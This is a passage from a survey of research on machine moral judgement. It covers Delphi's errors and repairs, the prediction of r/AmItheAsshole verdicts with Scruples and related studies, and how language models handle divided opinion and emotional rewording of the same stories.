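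This result is impressive, but the developers wrote the test themselves and found many mistakes elsewhere. Delphi classified practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. It also labelled telling someone to "break a leg" as rude. The most serious example was "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which it classified as okay, although it classified "performing genocide" as wrong. The developers attribute such errors to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions and can push the verdict in a positive direction. The blog programs had a similar weakness, since a few positive words near an action could outweigh everything else.

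### Newer models on the same labels

The published comparison with Delphi stops at GPT-4, but researchers have tested later models on some of the datasets in the Norm Bank. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 with ten kinds of instructions. On short scenarios from ETHICS, the best results were 96% for GPT-4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4, 93% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Delphi had scored 81.0% on the commonsense part of ETHICS after training on 100 more examples, and 69.0% on a harder version. Delphi's test also included long Reddit posts, but the newer models clearly do not need a Norm Bank to label simple cases.

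In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 chose the moral action in 98.8% of a sample of 400 Moral Stories, where guessing would give 50%. Models released since then are more capable, so these tests can hardly distinguish between leading systems. The datasets have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

Models are less accurate when they have to make finer distinctions. In the same study, GPT-5 and two older open models rated situations from Social Chemistry 101 on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", and matched the label only 50.2% to 56.8% of the time. Some of these mismatches may be due more to the labels than to the models, since one worker might choose "bad" where another would choose "very bad". The four models that Thomas and colleagues tested also did much worse on real disputes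 than on ETHICS. Their best scores on Reddit conflicts with five possible verdicts ranged from 59% to 66%.

### What the public found in 2021

In October 2021 the Allen Institute put Delphi on a public website where anyone could type in an action and read the model's verdict. Visitors eventually sent more than four million queries. Many visitors were looking for mistakes and soon found some.

The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe several of these in a piece for the Carnegie Council. Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15,000 or even $15 million "okay", and $15 billion "wasteful". It also classified mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children as immoral. Workers had good reason to condemn violence, but Delphi applied their disapproval to a case where nobody could get hurt. Other users got it to produce verdicts that were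 racist, sexist or in favour of genocide.

Within days, the developers added a disclaimer. They later made visitors accept terms and conditions that described Delphi as a research project. By version 1.0.4, some of the worst answers had disappeared, including the one about potatoes. Answers also changed on questions that divide the public. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, note that an early version reportedly answered "it's murder" to "aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "it's acceptable", although American opinion had not reversed between the two versions.

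These examples show that accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to how a model performs when the public chooses the questions, since few crowdworkers would think to ask about violent potato mashing. The examples don't show how often Delphi was wrong, because people share the strangest answers they can find. Allen and Karlan were more worried about visitors who were not trying to break the system, because those visitors might never discover its flaws and could treat it as an authority.

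### The human-rights test

Jiang and colleagues looked for prejudice more systematically. They wrote 38 sentence templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "[group] have the right to equal pay", and filled each one with 213 identities, from "women" to "people from North Korea". This produced 8,094 statements. They assumed that everybody has every right in the declaration and counted any answer other than agreement as evidence of bias.

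Delphi gave the wrong answer for 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The error rate was highest, at 6.07%, for groups defined by wealth or social class, with poor and homeless people among the most affected. It was 2.96% for continents of origin and 1.81% for countries. Delphi made no errors for gender or sexual orientation. It also denied some rights to wealthy people and beautiful people, though less often.

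The researchers then changed the wording from "have the right" to "should have the right", and the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 statements. The original wording is ambiguous because "People from North Korea have the right to…" could be a moral claim or a claim about North Korean law, and disagreeing with the legal claim may be correct. Most of the original 1.3% error rate could therefore reflect facts the model associates with these groups. The remaining errors, which again affected homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to excuse.

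The test is narrow because all its statements concern rights. It does not show whether Delphi would judge the same action differently depending on whether a homeless person or a banker did it, which is a more direct risk in a program that classifies actions.

### Repairing Delphi with more data

To make an improved version, Delphi+, the developers selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the website. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities such as religion or nationality. At least three crowdworkers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced 200,000 new examples. When the workers disagreed, the developers kept the different answers.

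Training on these examples along with the Norm Bank reduced the error rate in the human-rights test from 1.30% to 0.68%, and from 0.19% to 0.14% with "should", a difference of only about four statements. The error rate fell from 6.07% to 2.02% for wealth and social class but rose from 0.22% to 0.44% for religion. Performance on the Norm Bank stayed almost the same.

This method is practical, but it can only fix errors that somebody has noticed. It also depends on workers being willing to correct Delphi, and showing them its answer first may have made them more likely to accept it.

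### Checking a verdict against rules

The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, leaves the trained model unchanged and compares its verdict with other judgements about the same action. Some of these come from running Delphi on GPT-3 paraphrases of the action and on parts of the original action.

Other judgements come from explicit rules based on ten principles, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed as the core of common morality. The program applies them using COMET, a language model that generates likely causes and effects of an event. For "shooting a bear to save your child", COMET produces phrases such as "kills a bear" and "to protect yourself". The program counts the words associated with each principle, so this stage relies on word lists much as the blog programs did.

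The program then looks for pairs of judgements that conflict, for instance because two paraphrases have different labels, and decides which judgements to discard. It does this by maximising

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps judgement i and 0 if it discards it, and wᵢ is the weight of that judgement. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the program discards at least one of the two. The score therefore rises when the program keeps a judgement or resolves a conflict. This is a maximum satisfiability problem, in which a program tries to satisfy as many conditions as possible. A vote among the remaining judgements then decides the label.

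The table illustrates this with the case of genocide and jobs. Delphi's labels for the full phrase and for "performing genocide" are real, but the other phrases and labels are invented. The weights are the ones the developers used.

| Judgement | Source | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Performing genocide if it creates jobs" | Delphi, original phrase | acceptable | 3 |
| B. "Committing genocide to create jobs" | Delphi, paraphrase | bad | 3 |
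| C. "Carrying out genocide so that people have work" | Delphi, paraphrase | bad | 3 |
| D. "Performing genocide" | Delphi, part | bad | 1 |
| E. "Creating jobs" | Delphi, part | good | 1 |
| F. "Do not kill" | Rule | bad | 1 |

Suppose the only conflicts are between A and each of B, C, D and F. Keeping everything gives 12 points for the weights and none for resolved conflicts. Discarding A loses 3 points but resolves all four conflicts, for a total of 9 + 4 = 13. No other choice scores higher, so the program discards A. The vote among the remaining judgements is four to one for "bad".

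Jiang and colleagues show a graph for a similar query, "mass genocide for greater good". Delphi had classified it as neutral, but most of the related judgements were negative, and the final answer was negative too.

In the worked example, "bad" would have won the vote even if A had stayed. Asking several related questions corrects the mistake, while the constraint solving identifies the answer that does not fit. The rules are also weaker than the term "top-down constraints" suggests. A rule has a weight of 1 and Delphi's judgement of the full phrase has a weight of 3, so a single rule can't overturn that judgement. If Delphi had also judged both paraphrases acceptable, the rule "do not kill" might not have been enough to make the final answer "bad".

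The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public website and reduced it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Its main advantage may be that a person can see which judgements conflicted and change a rule or a weight. This is harder with Delphi alone, which can only be corrected by more training. *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, the online release by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues that accompanies the study, includes the code for all three systems. Researchers can request the Norm Bank through a form and contact the developers for the trained models.

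### Which moral theory the answers fit

Delphi's answers might follow a moral theory even though nobody gave it one. Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi version 1.0.4 with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They had to adapt the questions, because people answer on a scale of six or seven points and Delphi had only three classes. For two of the questionnaires, they turned each item about what makes an action right or wrong into ten statements and combined Delphi's answers.

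One questionnaire measures the importance of autonomy (personal rights and freedom), community and divinity (religion and purity). Delphi's answers gave most weight to autonomy and least to community. On another, based on moral foundations theory, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Fraser and colleagues observe that this pattern resembles the views of young, liberal, well-educated Americans, a group that probably did much of the labelling.

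They also tested Delphi for utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good. Its answers agreed with every item that treats all people's welfare as equally important, but disagreed with every item that permits harming someone for a greater good, including torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. The disagreements fit deontology better, since deontologists hold that some actions are wrong whatever their results.

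The trolley dilemma was an exception to this pattern. Delphi classified pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers towards one as acceptable, but pushing a man off a bridge to stop it as unacceptable. It also classified the sacrifice as unacceptable in all eight other dilemmas that Fraser and colleagues tried. They count the answer about the switch as an inconsistency. But people also find pushing less acceptable than pulling the switch, so one would expect roughly this difference from a model trained to predict people's judgements.

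Delphi's answers depended heavily on wording, so its questionnaire results are less certain than they appear from the scores. In one questionnaire, it agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so the researchers had to add words such as "sometimes" and "rarely" to find differences. Two statements about religion that should have had similar scores got 3.5 and 10 out of 10.

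Short stories about odd behaviour produced clearer results. Delphi classified the behaviour as wrong in all five stories where people did something disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. People who base their morality mainly on autonomy tend not to condemn such acts, so this result conflicts with the questionnaires. Delphi also labelled 11 of 16 breaches of convention "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. On a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, 330 people had given these breaches an average of 0.2. Delphi was trained on hundreds of thousands of rules about everything from table manners and noisy blenders to theft and violence, and its three classes could not separate minor wrongs from serious ones.

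## Predicting the verdicts of an online forum

Delphi learned from rules that crowdworkers wrote about stories from r/AmItheAsshole, but other researchers use the forum's own verdicts as labels. Posters describe a whole conflict, including their reasons, so the verdicts are based on far more information than an action phrase contains. The labels also cost almost nothing, since users have already posted millions of judgements.

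### How a thread becomes a label

The title of a story begins with "AITA" ("am I the asshole") or, if the writer has not acted yet, "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole"). Commenters start with a code for who was at fault and then explain their choice. Readers vote the comments up or down, and the code in the top-rated comment becomes the forum's official verdict.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) turned the codes into five classes. The table shows how often each class occurred in a sample of about 52,000 judgements. The last column shows what happens to each class in most later studies, which use only two labels.

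| Code | Stands for | Who is at fault | Share of judgements | Two-label version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 54.4% | Not at fault |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The writer | 29.8% | At fault |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% | Not at fault |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody | 4.8% | At fault |
| INFO | Not enough information | Undecided | 2.1% | Left out |

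The codes cover only blame. "Not at fault" applies both to a writer who did something generous and to one who refused to lend a car, so a program trained on these labels can't learn to recognise praiseworthy actions.

Reducing a thread to one label loses a lot of information, and the label can depend on the method. Suppose 100 people comment on a story, and 38 write NTA, 34 YTA, 20 ESH and 8 NAH (these numbers are invented). A researcher who picks the most common code, NTA, will record that the other party was at fault. A researcher who first merges the codes into those that blame the writer and those that don't will find that 54 of the 100 put at least some of the blame on the writer, and will record that the writer was at fault. The official verdict is instead the code in the comment readers liked best, so it could be NAH, meaning nobody was at fault, even though only 8 people chose that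 code.

Whichever method the researcher uses, the label doesn't show how many of the 100 commenters disagreed with it. Merging verdicts also hides whether the writer was solely to blame or shared the blame. Commenters use INFO when the story omits something that would decide the question, so a classifier trained without it will give a verdict on every story, however incomplete.

### Keeping the split in the data

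Lourie and colleagues' dataset, Scruples, avoids some of these losses by recording how many people chose each code. It contains 32,766 stories, which they call anecdotes, from November 2018 to April 2019, and 626,714 judgements. In one story, the writer told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven commenters sided with the writer. The task is to predict the whole distribution of votes from a story's title and text.

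An ordinary classifier does this badly because it returns a single probability for each code. If the probability of YTA is 50%, half the forum may blame the writer, or the forum may be unanimous and the classifier may be unable to tell which way. Lourie and colleagues changed the last step of the calculation to separate these two cases. A language model produces a raw score zⱼ for each code j, and the new step converts it into a positive number:

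αⱼ = e^zⱼ, with an average predicted share of αⱼ / Σα

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 100%. The average share is the same as in an ordinary classifier, but the size of the α values adds new information.

Suppose there are only two codes, "writer" and "other". If α is 50 for both, the share of commenters who blame the writer is very likely to be between 40% and 60%, so the prediction is a divided forum. If α is 0.5 for both, the average share is still 50%, but there is a 41% chance that more than nine in ten commenters choose the same code.

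Training then compares these predictions with the actual votes. The probability that all n commenters choose "other" is

(α/2α) × ((α + 1)/(2α + 1)) × … × ((α + n − 1)/(2α + n − 1))

For the seven votes against the salesperson, this gives a probability of 21% when α is 0.5 and 1% when α is 50. Training makes the real votes more probable, so it would shift a model away from predicting a divided forum for this story.

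Lourie and colleagues found a small improvement in cross-entropy, a penalty that increases when a model gives a low probability to the votes people cast. A model that gives all five codes the same probability scores 1.609. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, scored 1.046 with the ordinary last step and 1.030 with the Dirichlet one. A simpler method, which trains the model on the share of votes for each code, did just as well on a separate set of stories, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping all the votes. Unlike the simpler method, the Dirichlet version can distinguish a divided forum from an uncertain model, though cross-entropy does not directly measure this.

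No model could reach zero on this test, because even someone who knew what share of the forum would choose each code could not predict how a particular handful of commenters would vote. Lourie and colleagues estimated that such a person would score 0.742, so RoBERTa was still far from the best possible result. When the task was to name the most common code, the F-score averaged over the five codes was 0.305 for RoBERTa, 0.490 for people and an estimated 0.707 for someone who knew the true shares.

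Lourie and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which of two short actions was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. On these pairs, the best model's F-score was 0.783, close to the 0.804 for people. They conclude that the main difficulty is understanding complicated stories, since the model could learn simple ethical judgements quite well. This is plausible, but choosing between two actions is also easier than choosing among five codes, three of which are rare.

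The votes are a rough measure of the forum's opinion because half of the stories have eight judgements or fewer. If the forum is evenly divided on a story, the share on each side in a random sample of eight judgements will typically be off by about 18 percentage points.

### Reading a comment is easier than judging a story

Some studies report accuracies of nearly 90% on forum data. The meaning of such a figure depends on whether the program's input was the story or a comment about it.

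In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) collected 1.26 million comments from 7,500 posts and trained four programs to tell whether a comment blamed the post's writer. BERT with further training was right 89% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that counts words and 64% for always answering "not at fault". Botzer and colleagues then used this approach to find judgements in forums that have no codes. But the program only has to recognise a judgement that somebody else has made. "You" and "because" were among the words most typical of comments that blamed the post's writer, presumably because people who blame someone address that person and give reasons.

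*Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) tests BERT on both tasks. BERT was 86% accurate on about 600,000 comments with the verdict codes removed, but only 62% accurate on 97,000 posts. The forum had cleared about 75% of the posts' writers, so always predicting that verdict would have been more accurate. The training gave extra weight to the rarer label, which makes BERT predict blame more often. It predicted blame for 62% of the writers the forum had blamed, but only 38% of its predictions of blame matched the forum's verdict. BERT also reads at most 512 word pieces, so it missed the end of many long stories.

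The researchers then searched 5,000 posts for words and patterns that go with each verdict. None was very informative. The forum cleared the writer in 87% of the 226 posts that mentioned "rent" and 65% of those that mentioned "edit", compared with 75% overall. The rate for "edit" may be lower because writers add one to defend themselves after the comments have turned against them. If so, the word reflects the forum's judgement and is no help in predicting it. Lourie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the original text of each story, which a bot on the forum saves.

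Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022), in *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, also worked with posts, using about 110,000 from 2020 and 2021. In their main test the forum had cleared 78% of the writers, and all four models they tried were 78% accurate. Two of the models cleared everyone. BERT blamed 377 of 27,680 writers and was right about 203 of them, but it missed another 5,823. Accuracy hides this failure, so Alhassan and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient:

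MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of writers correctly blamed, TN the number correctly cleared, FP the number wrongly blamed and FN the number wrongly cleared. The result is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the actual verdicts. BERT scored 0.09, RoBERTa 0.10 and the other two models 0.

Results were much better on two smaller sets with equal numbers of blamed and cleared writers. Accuracy reached 81% on the set of medium-length posts and 88% on the set of long ones. Alhassan and colleagues suggest that long posts contain more regular patterns.

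A less encouraging explanation is that a model may be able to find the label by checking a post's length. Each of these sets lists 24,000 posts in which the forum blamed the writer, but the whole collection contains only 24,105 such posts. Almost all of them must therefore be in both sets, even though one set is described as having posts of 316 to 512 words and the other as having only longer posts. The researchers seem to have applied the length limits only to posts in which the forum cleared the writer. If so, the forum blamed the writer of every short post in the "long" set.

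The published results fit this explanation closely. About three quarters of all posts have 512 words or fewer. If the same is true of blamed posts, classifying the writer of every short post as blamed would identify about 75% of the blamed writers with no false positives, for an accuracy of 87.5%. RoBERTa identified 75% of the blamed writers, misclassified 1% of the others and was 87% accurate. The 88% figure is therefore poor evidence that a program can predict moral verdicts from stories.

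### Predicting what one person will say

If commenters disagree, a program might do better by predicting each person's verdict separately. Some people may be strict about money or side with parents, and their earlier comments could reveal this. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, tested the idea on 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters, using only YTA and NTA. Their programs received the title of a story and some information about the commenter, which ranged from an identification number in the simplest version to the average embedding of the person's other comments on the forum in another.

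The best version was right 86.1% of the time when the researchers split the verdicts at random into training and test data. But with this split, the training data often included other people's verdicts on the same story, so the program could learn how the forum had judged the story and repeat that judgement. Accuracy was almost the same, at 86.0%, for commenters who were not in the training data. For stories that were not in the training data, accuracy fell to between 66.5% and 69.6%, depending on the method, which is lower than the 71% that always answering NTA would have scored.

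The programs' average F-score across the two labels was 53% to 56%, above the baseline of 50%. Scores were higher for conflicts within families than for those between strangers or co-workers, and Plepi and colleagues concluded that personal information helps more when the people in the story are close. However, they did not test a version without personal information on this task, so family conflicts may simply be easier to predict.

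The table compares these results with those of a program that always gives the most common label. It leaves out the two balanced sets because of the problem with post length.

| Study | What the program classified | Always the most common label | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botzer and colleagues | Comments | 64% | 89% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Comments | 66% | 86% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Stories | 75% | 62% |
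| Alhassan and colleagues | Stories | 78% | 78% |
| Plepi and colleagues | New stories, one commenter at a time | 71% | 70% |

No program that had to judge a new story was more accurate than this baseline. The language models in these studies were small by current standards, the largest with about 350 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what newer systems can do.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

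*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives a typical prompt for having a model judge a story without further training. The prompt describes the model as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas, defines the five codes, and asks for one code and a paragraph of explanation. A program can then extract the code from the reply.

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared the verdicts of seven models with the forum's on more than 10,000 stories. The models often disagreed with the forum and agreed little with each other, although each was fairly consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The low agreement between models trained on much the same web pages suggests that moral judgement depends on more than having read enough text.

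The 2025 models that Thomas and colleagues tested reached at most 66% on such five-way verdicts. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (May 2026) ranks newer models on 3,023 dilemmas, but models have improved since then, and there seem to be no published comparisons between the forum and the strongest models of late 2026. A higher score on matching a single verdict would not show how well a model represents the people who disagreed with that verdict.

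The instruction to choose a code also makes the models look more decisive than they are in ordinary use. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) used stories that had divided the forum to write questions in the style of a person asking a chatbot for advice. None of the four models refused to help, but three (GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models) more often discussed the situation without saying who was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time. Coverage, in the sense of returning a verdict, is close to 100% when the instructions require a code and much lower when they don't. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model classified the answers, and the two people who checked a sample of its work agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.45).

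When a model gives a verdict, it usually gives the same one if asked again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is mainly about how verdicts change when a story is rewritten, but it first measures how much they vary when the story stays the same. The study had four models judge each of 200 stories 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of the answers, which is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five codes. One different answer out of 15 gives about 0.15. The average was 0.04 for GPT-4.1, 0.06 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.09 for Qwen2.5 and 0.16 for DeepSeek V3.

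If a story divides the forum in half, a model that returns the same verdict every time doesn't show that anyone would disagree.

### The gap between a model and a divided forum

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured this problem with 1,618 dilemmas from the forum and 51,776 human judgements, or 32 per dilemma on average. They kept only NTA and YTA comments and relabelled them "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, and compared the two shares:

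gap = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of model answers that were "acceptable"|

Suppose 20 of 32 commenters (62.5%) find an action acceptable, and a model answers "acceptable" 30 times out of 32 (93.75%). The shares differ by about 31 percentage points, but the majority verdict is the same, so a test that compared only the final labels would count this as complete agreement.

#### Keeping out memorised posts

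Language models are trained on large amounts of Reddit text, so a model might repeat a verdict from its training data. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues used posts from the second half of 2024, after the GPT models' training cut-off. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each story without the forum's typical language and structure. Finally, they asked the same model three times whether each rewritten story came from r/AmItheAsshole and kept only those for which the answer was never yes. This left 7.2% of the 22,451 posts.

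The dates are probably the strongest protection against memorisation, since a model can't have memorised a post written after its training ended. The last step mainly removes stories that still sound like the forum, whether or not a model has memorised them, and the stories that remain are unusual. The people on the forum judged the original posts, while the models judged shorter retellings, so some of the gap may come from details that the retellings left out or changed.

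#### What a gap of 0.25 means

The best single models were from OpenAI, with an average gap of about 0.25, and o1 had a gap of 0.23. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help. A panel of all the models, with each answering some of the questions, reduced the gap to 0.22. Agreement was good when at least 90% of people gave the same answer. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave a single answer, usually "acceptable".

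Two very simple programs provide a baseline for these figures. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size, with consensus levels of 50–60%, 60–70% and so on up to 100%. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each group, a program that answered "acceptable" half the time, whatever the story, would have a gap of about 0.05 in the most divided group and 0.45 in the most united, with an average of 0.25. A program that always gave the majority's answer would have a gap of about 0.45 in the most divided group and 0.05 in the most united, and would also average 0.25.

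The best single models did little better on average than a program that ignores the story. They resemble the second program more than the first, because they do well where people agree and badly where they don't. Some of the increase in the gap is therefore built into the measure, since even a model that always picks the more popular side will have a larger gap whenever consensus falls.

Chance explains only part of the gap. Two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average, well below the 0.34 for the GPT models.

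A more basic problem is that asking a model the same question repeatedly may be the wrong way to find out what it can predict about disagreement. How much the answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. For the same models, the panel's gap was 0.29 at a temperature of 0 and 0.22 at 1. None of the methods that Russo and colleagues tested asks a model directly what share of people would find the action acceptable. A model could answer that question well and still give the same verdict 32 times in a row. The gap is a fair measure of what users see when they ask for a verdict, but it may underestimate how well a program could describe a range of opinion.

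#### The values in the explanations

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. A language model extracted the moral values from each explanation, and the researchers sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, such as honesty and autonomy. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The two lists shared nine values. The largest difference was in autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of mentions by models and 5.5% by people.

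Some difference of this kind is to be expected, because the human explanations came from thousands of people with different writing styles, while the models answered a fixed request for a concise reason. This doesn't explain the concentration on autonomy as easily. A chatbot that treats most family conflicts as questions of personal freedom will tend to excuse people who put their own wishes first, and may offer little guidance on what relatives owe each other.

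To widen the range, the researchers gave the models a different set of values for each answer, drawn at random in proportion to how often people had mentioned them in dilemmas on the same topic. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and the top ten values' share of mentions from 81.6% to 51.3%. The result suggests that models can produce a more realistic spread of verdicts if their instructions vary. But the proportions came from people's comments on the same collection of dilemmas used for the test. The method would be more convincing if it also worked on stories that weren't used to calculate the proportions.

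### Whether the votes are independent

Most of these studies treat the votes on a story as separate opinions. Lourie and colleagues, for example, assume that each judgement is an independent draw from the community when they estimate the best possible score. But on Reddit, people can read other comments before writing their own, and Botzer and colleagues warn that early votes can influence later ones.

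*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, September 2026) shows that such influence is possible even when people see no arguments. In the experiment, each of 2,159 participants received two stories from a set of 135, decided whether the writer was at fault and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of the forum's commenters agreed with them, while a control group chose a topic for the story instead. Everyone then answered again.

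Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgements in the control group and 15.9% among participants who saw how others had voted. The effect was larger for judgements that turned out to be in the minority, of which 27.3% weakened, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority.

Seeing the votes also made some people more confident. Among participants who did not start at the highest level of confidence, the share whose judgement strengthened rose from 8.6% to 25.9%, and strengthening was more common among those in the majority. Both effects favour the majority. If the same thing happens on the forum, people who disagree with the early comments may change their minds or say nothing, and the final count will show more agreement than if everyone had judged the story alone.

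A third group saw how many commenters on each side had sounded certain, but not the total number on each side. In this group, 10.6% of judgements weakened. Participants who saw both figures weakened their judgements in 12.1% of cases, and did so less often when the commenters who agreed with them seemed more certain. A confident minority might therefore resist some of the pressure from a larger group.

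The size of these effects on Reddit itself is unknown. Participants saw exact percentages in a simple diagram, while a forum user sees a list of comments with arguments and jokes. Chen and colleagues also chose mostly divisive stories. In 105 of the 135, at least 30% of commenters held the minority view. Since people were more likely to waver when more commenters disagreed with them, an ordinary story would probably have a smaller effect.

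Even weak influence can matter when researchers calculate how much they have learned from a large number of votes. If n votes have a correlation of r with each other, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. With 50 votes and a correlation of only 0.05 (an invented figure), the result is 14.5. A story with 50 comments would then be a much less precise guide to the community's opinion than it appears to be.

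Chen and colleagues measured the forum's opinion by counting comments instead of upvotes, because people tend to upvote the side that is already winning. This probably helps, but commenters can copy each other too. In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, participants gave their first answers before seeing any votes, so these 4,318 answers, about 32 per story, are closer to independent judgements. Comparing them with the forum's votes on the same stories could show roughly how much the forum exaggerates agreement, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

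## When the same action is told differently

Someone who breaks a promise has done the same thing whether they describe it cheerfully or tearfully. If a classifier responds to the action, its label should usually stay the same. Researchers test this by changing one feature of a text while keeping the action fixed, then measuring the share of labels that change, called the flip rate.

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text because its output is partly random. Suppose a model judges 100 stories, and 9 of its verdicts change after a researcher alters the weather in every story. If 6 verdicts change when the model judges the original stories again, the new weather accounts for only about 3 of the 9. The share of verdicts that change after an edit is hard to interpret without the share that change on a rerun, which not every study reports.

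A low flip rate does not prove good judgement, since a program that labels every action blameworthy never changes its verdict. Some changes in how an action is described should affect the verdict, because they reveal something about the person's reasons or attitude.

### Adding an emotion to an action

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang took 4,678 situations from r/AmItheAsshole that involve contested norms. For each one, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion from a list of twelve and added each to a separate version of the text. For example, a person buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated every version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

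Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, from the ETHICS dataset. The claims come in groups of four. In one group, the speaker expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner. Two of the claims give reasonable grounds (it is their anniversary, or the speaker's birthday) and two do not (his brother has died, or the speaker cheated on him). They counted a reversal when adding an emotion changed which pair had the higher average rating.

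| Rater | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
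| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

The largest effects all come from small models. The paper's abstract reports reversals in "up to 20% of cases", but that figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash reversed 3% or 4% of the groups. Reversals also include groups that a model ranked wrongly at first and correctly after the emotion was added, and weak models probably have more of these.

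The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. Each model received the original and both emotional versions together, with instructions to consider how much the emotions changed the action's acceptability. This could lead a model to rate the three versions differently. Saim and Jiang don't report how often ratings changed when a model rated the same text twice. Random variation would mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of situations, but it would add to the number of reversals.

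The four people rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating rose slightly with either kind of emotion, and only one of them, like most models, gave higher ratings with positive emotions and lower ratings with negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people's ratings do not shift systematically as models' do. Four raters are too few to establish this, especially since their individual shifts for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. GPT-5.1's shifts were also no larger than the human averages, so any gap between people and models is mainly found in the smaller models.

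### When an emotion is evidence

Remorse was the clearest exception to the general pattern. Although it is an unpleasant emotion, it raised the ratings given by most models and by all four people. Relief often lowered the ratings, and Saim and Jiang suggest that a person who feels relieved may have expected to get into trouble.

Whether a classifier should respond to remorse depends on whether its label applies to the action or the person. Buying the puppy is equally acceptable whether or not the buyer regrets it, so remorse should not affect a judgement of the action. It can reasonably affect a judgement of the buyer, because somebody who regrets an action seems to recognise the objection to it. The scale in this experiment does not separate the two judgements, since a rating of 7 covers both acceptable and praiseworthy actions.

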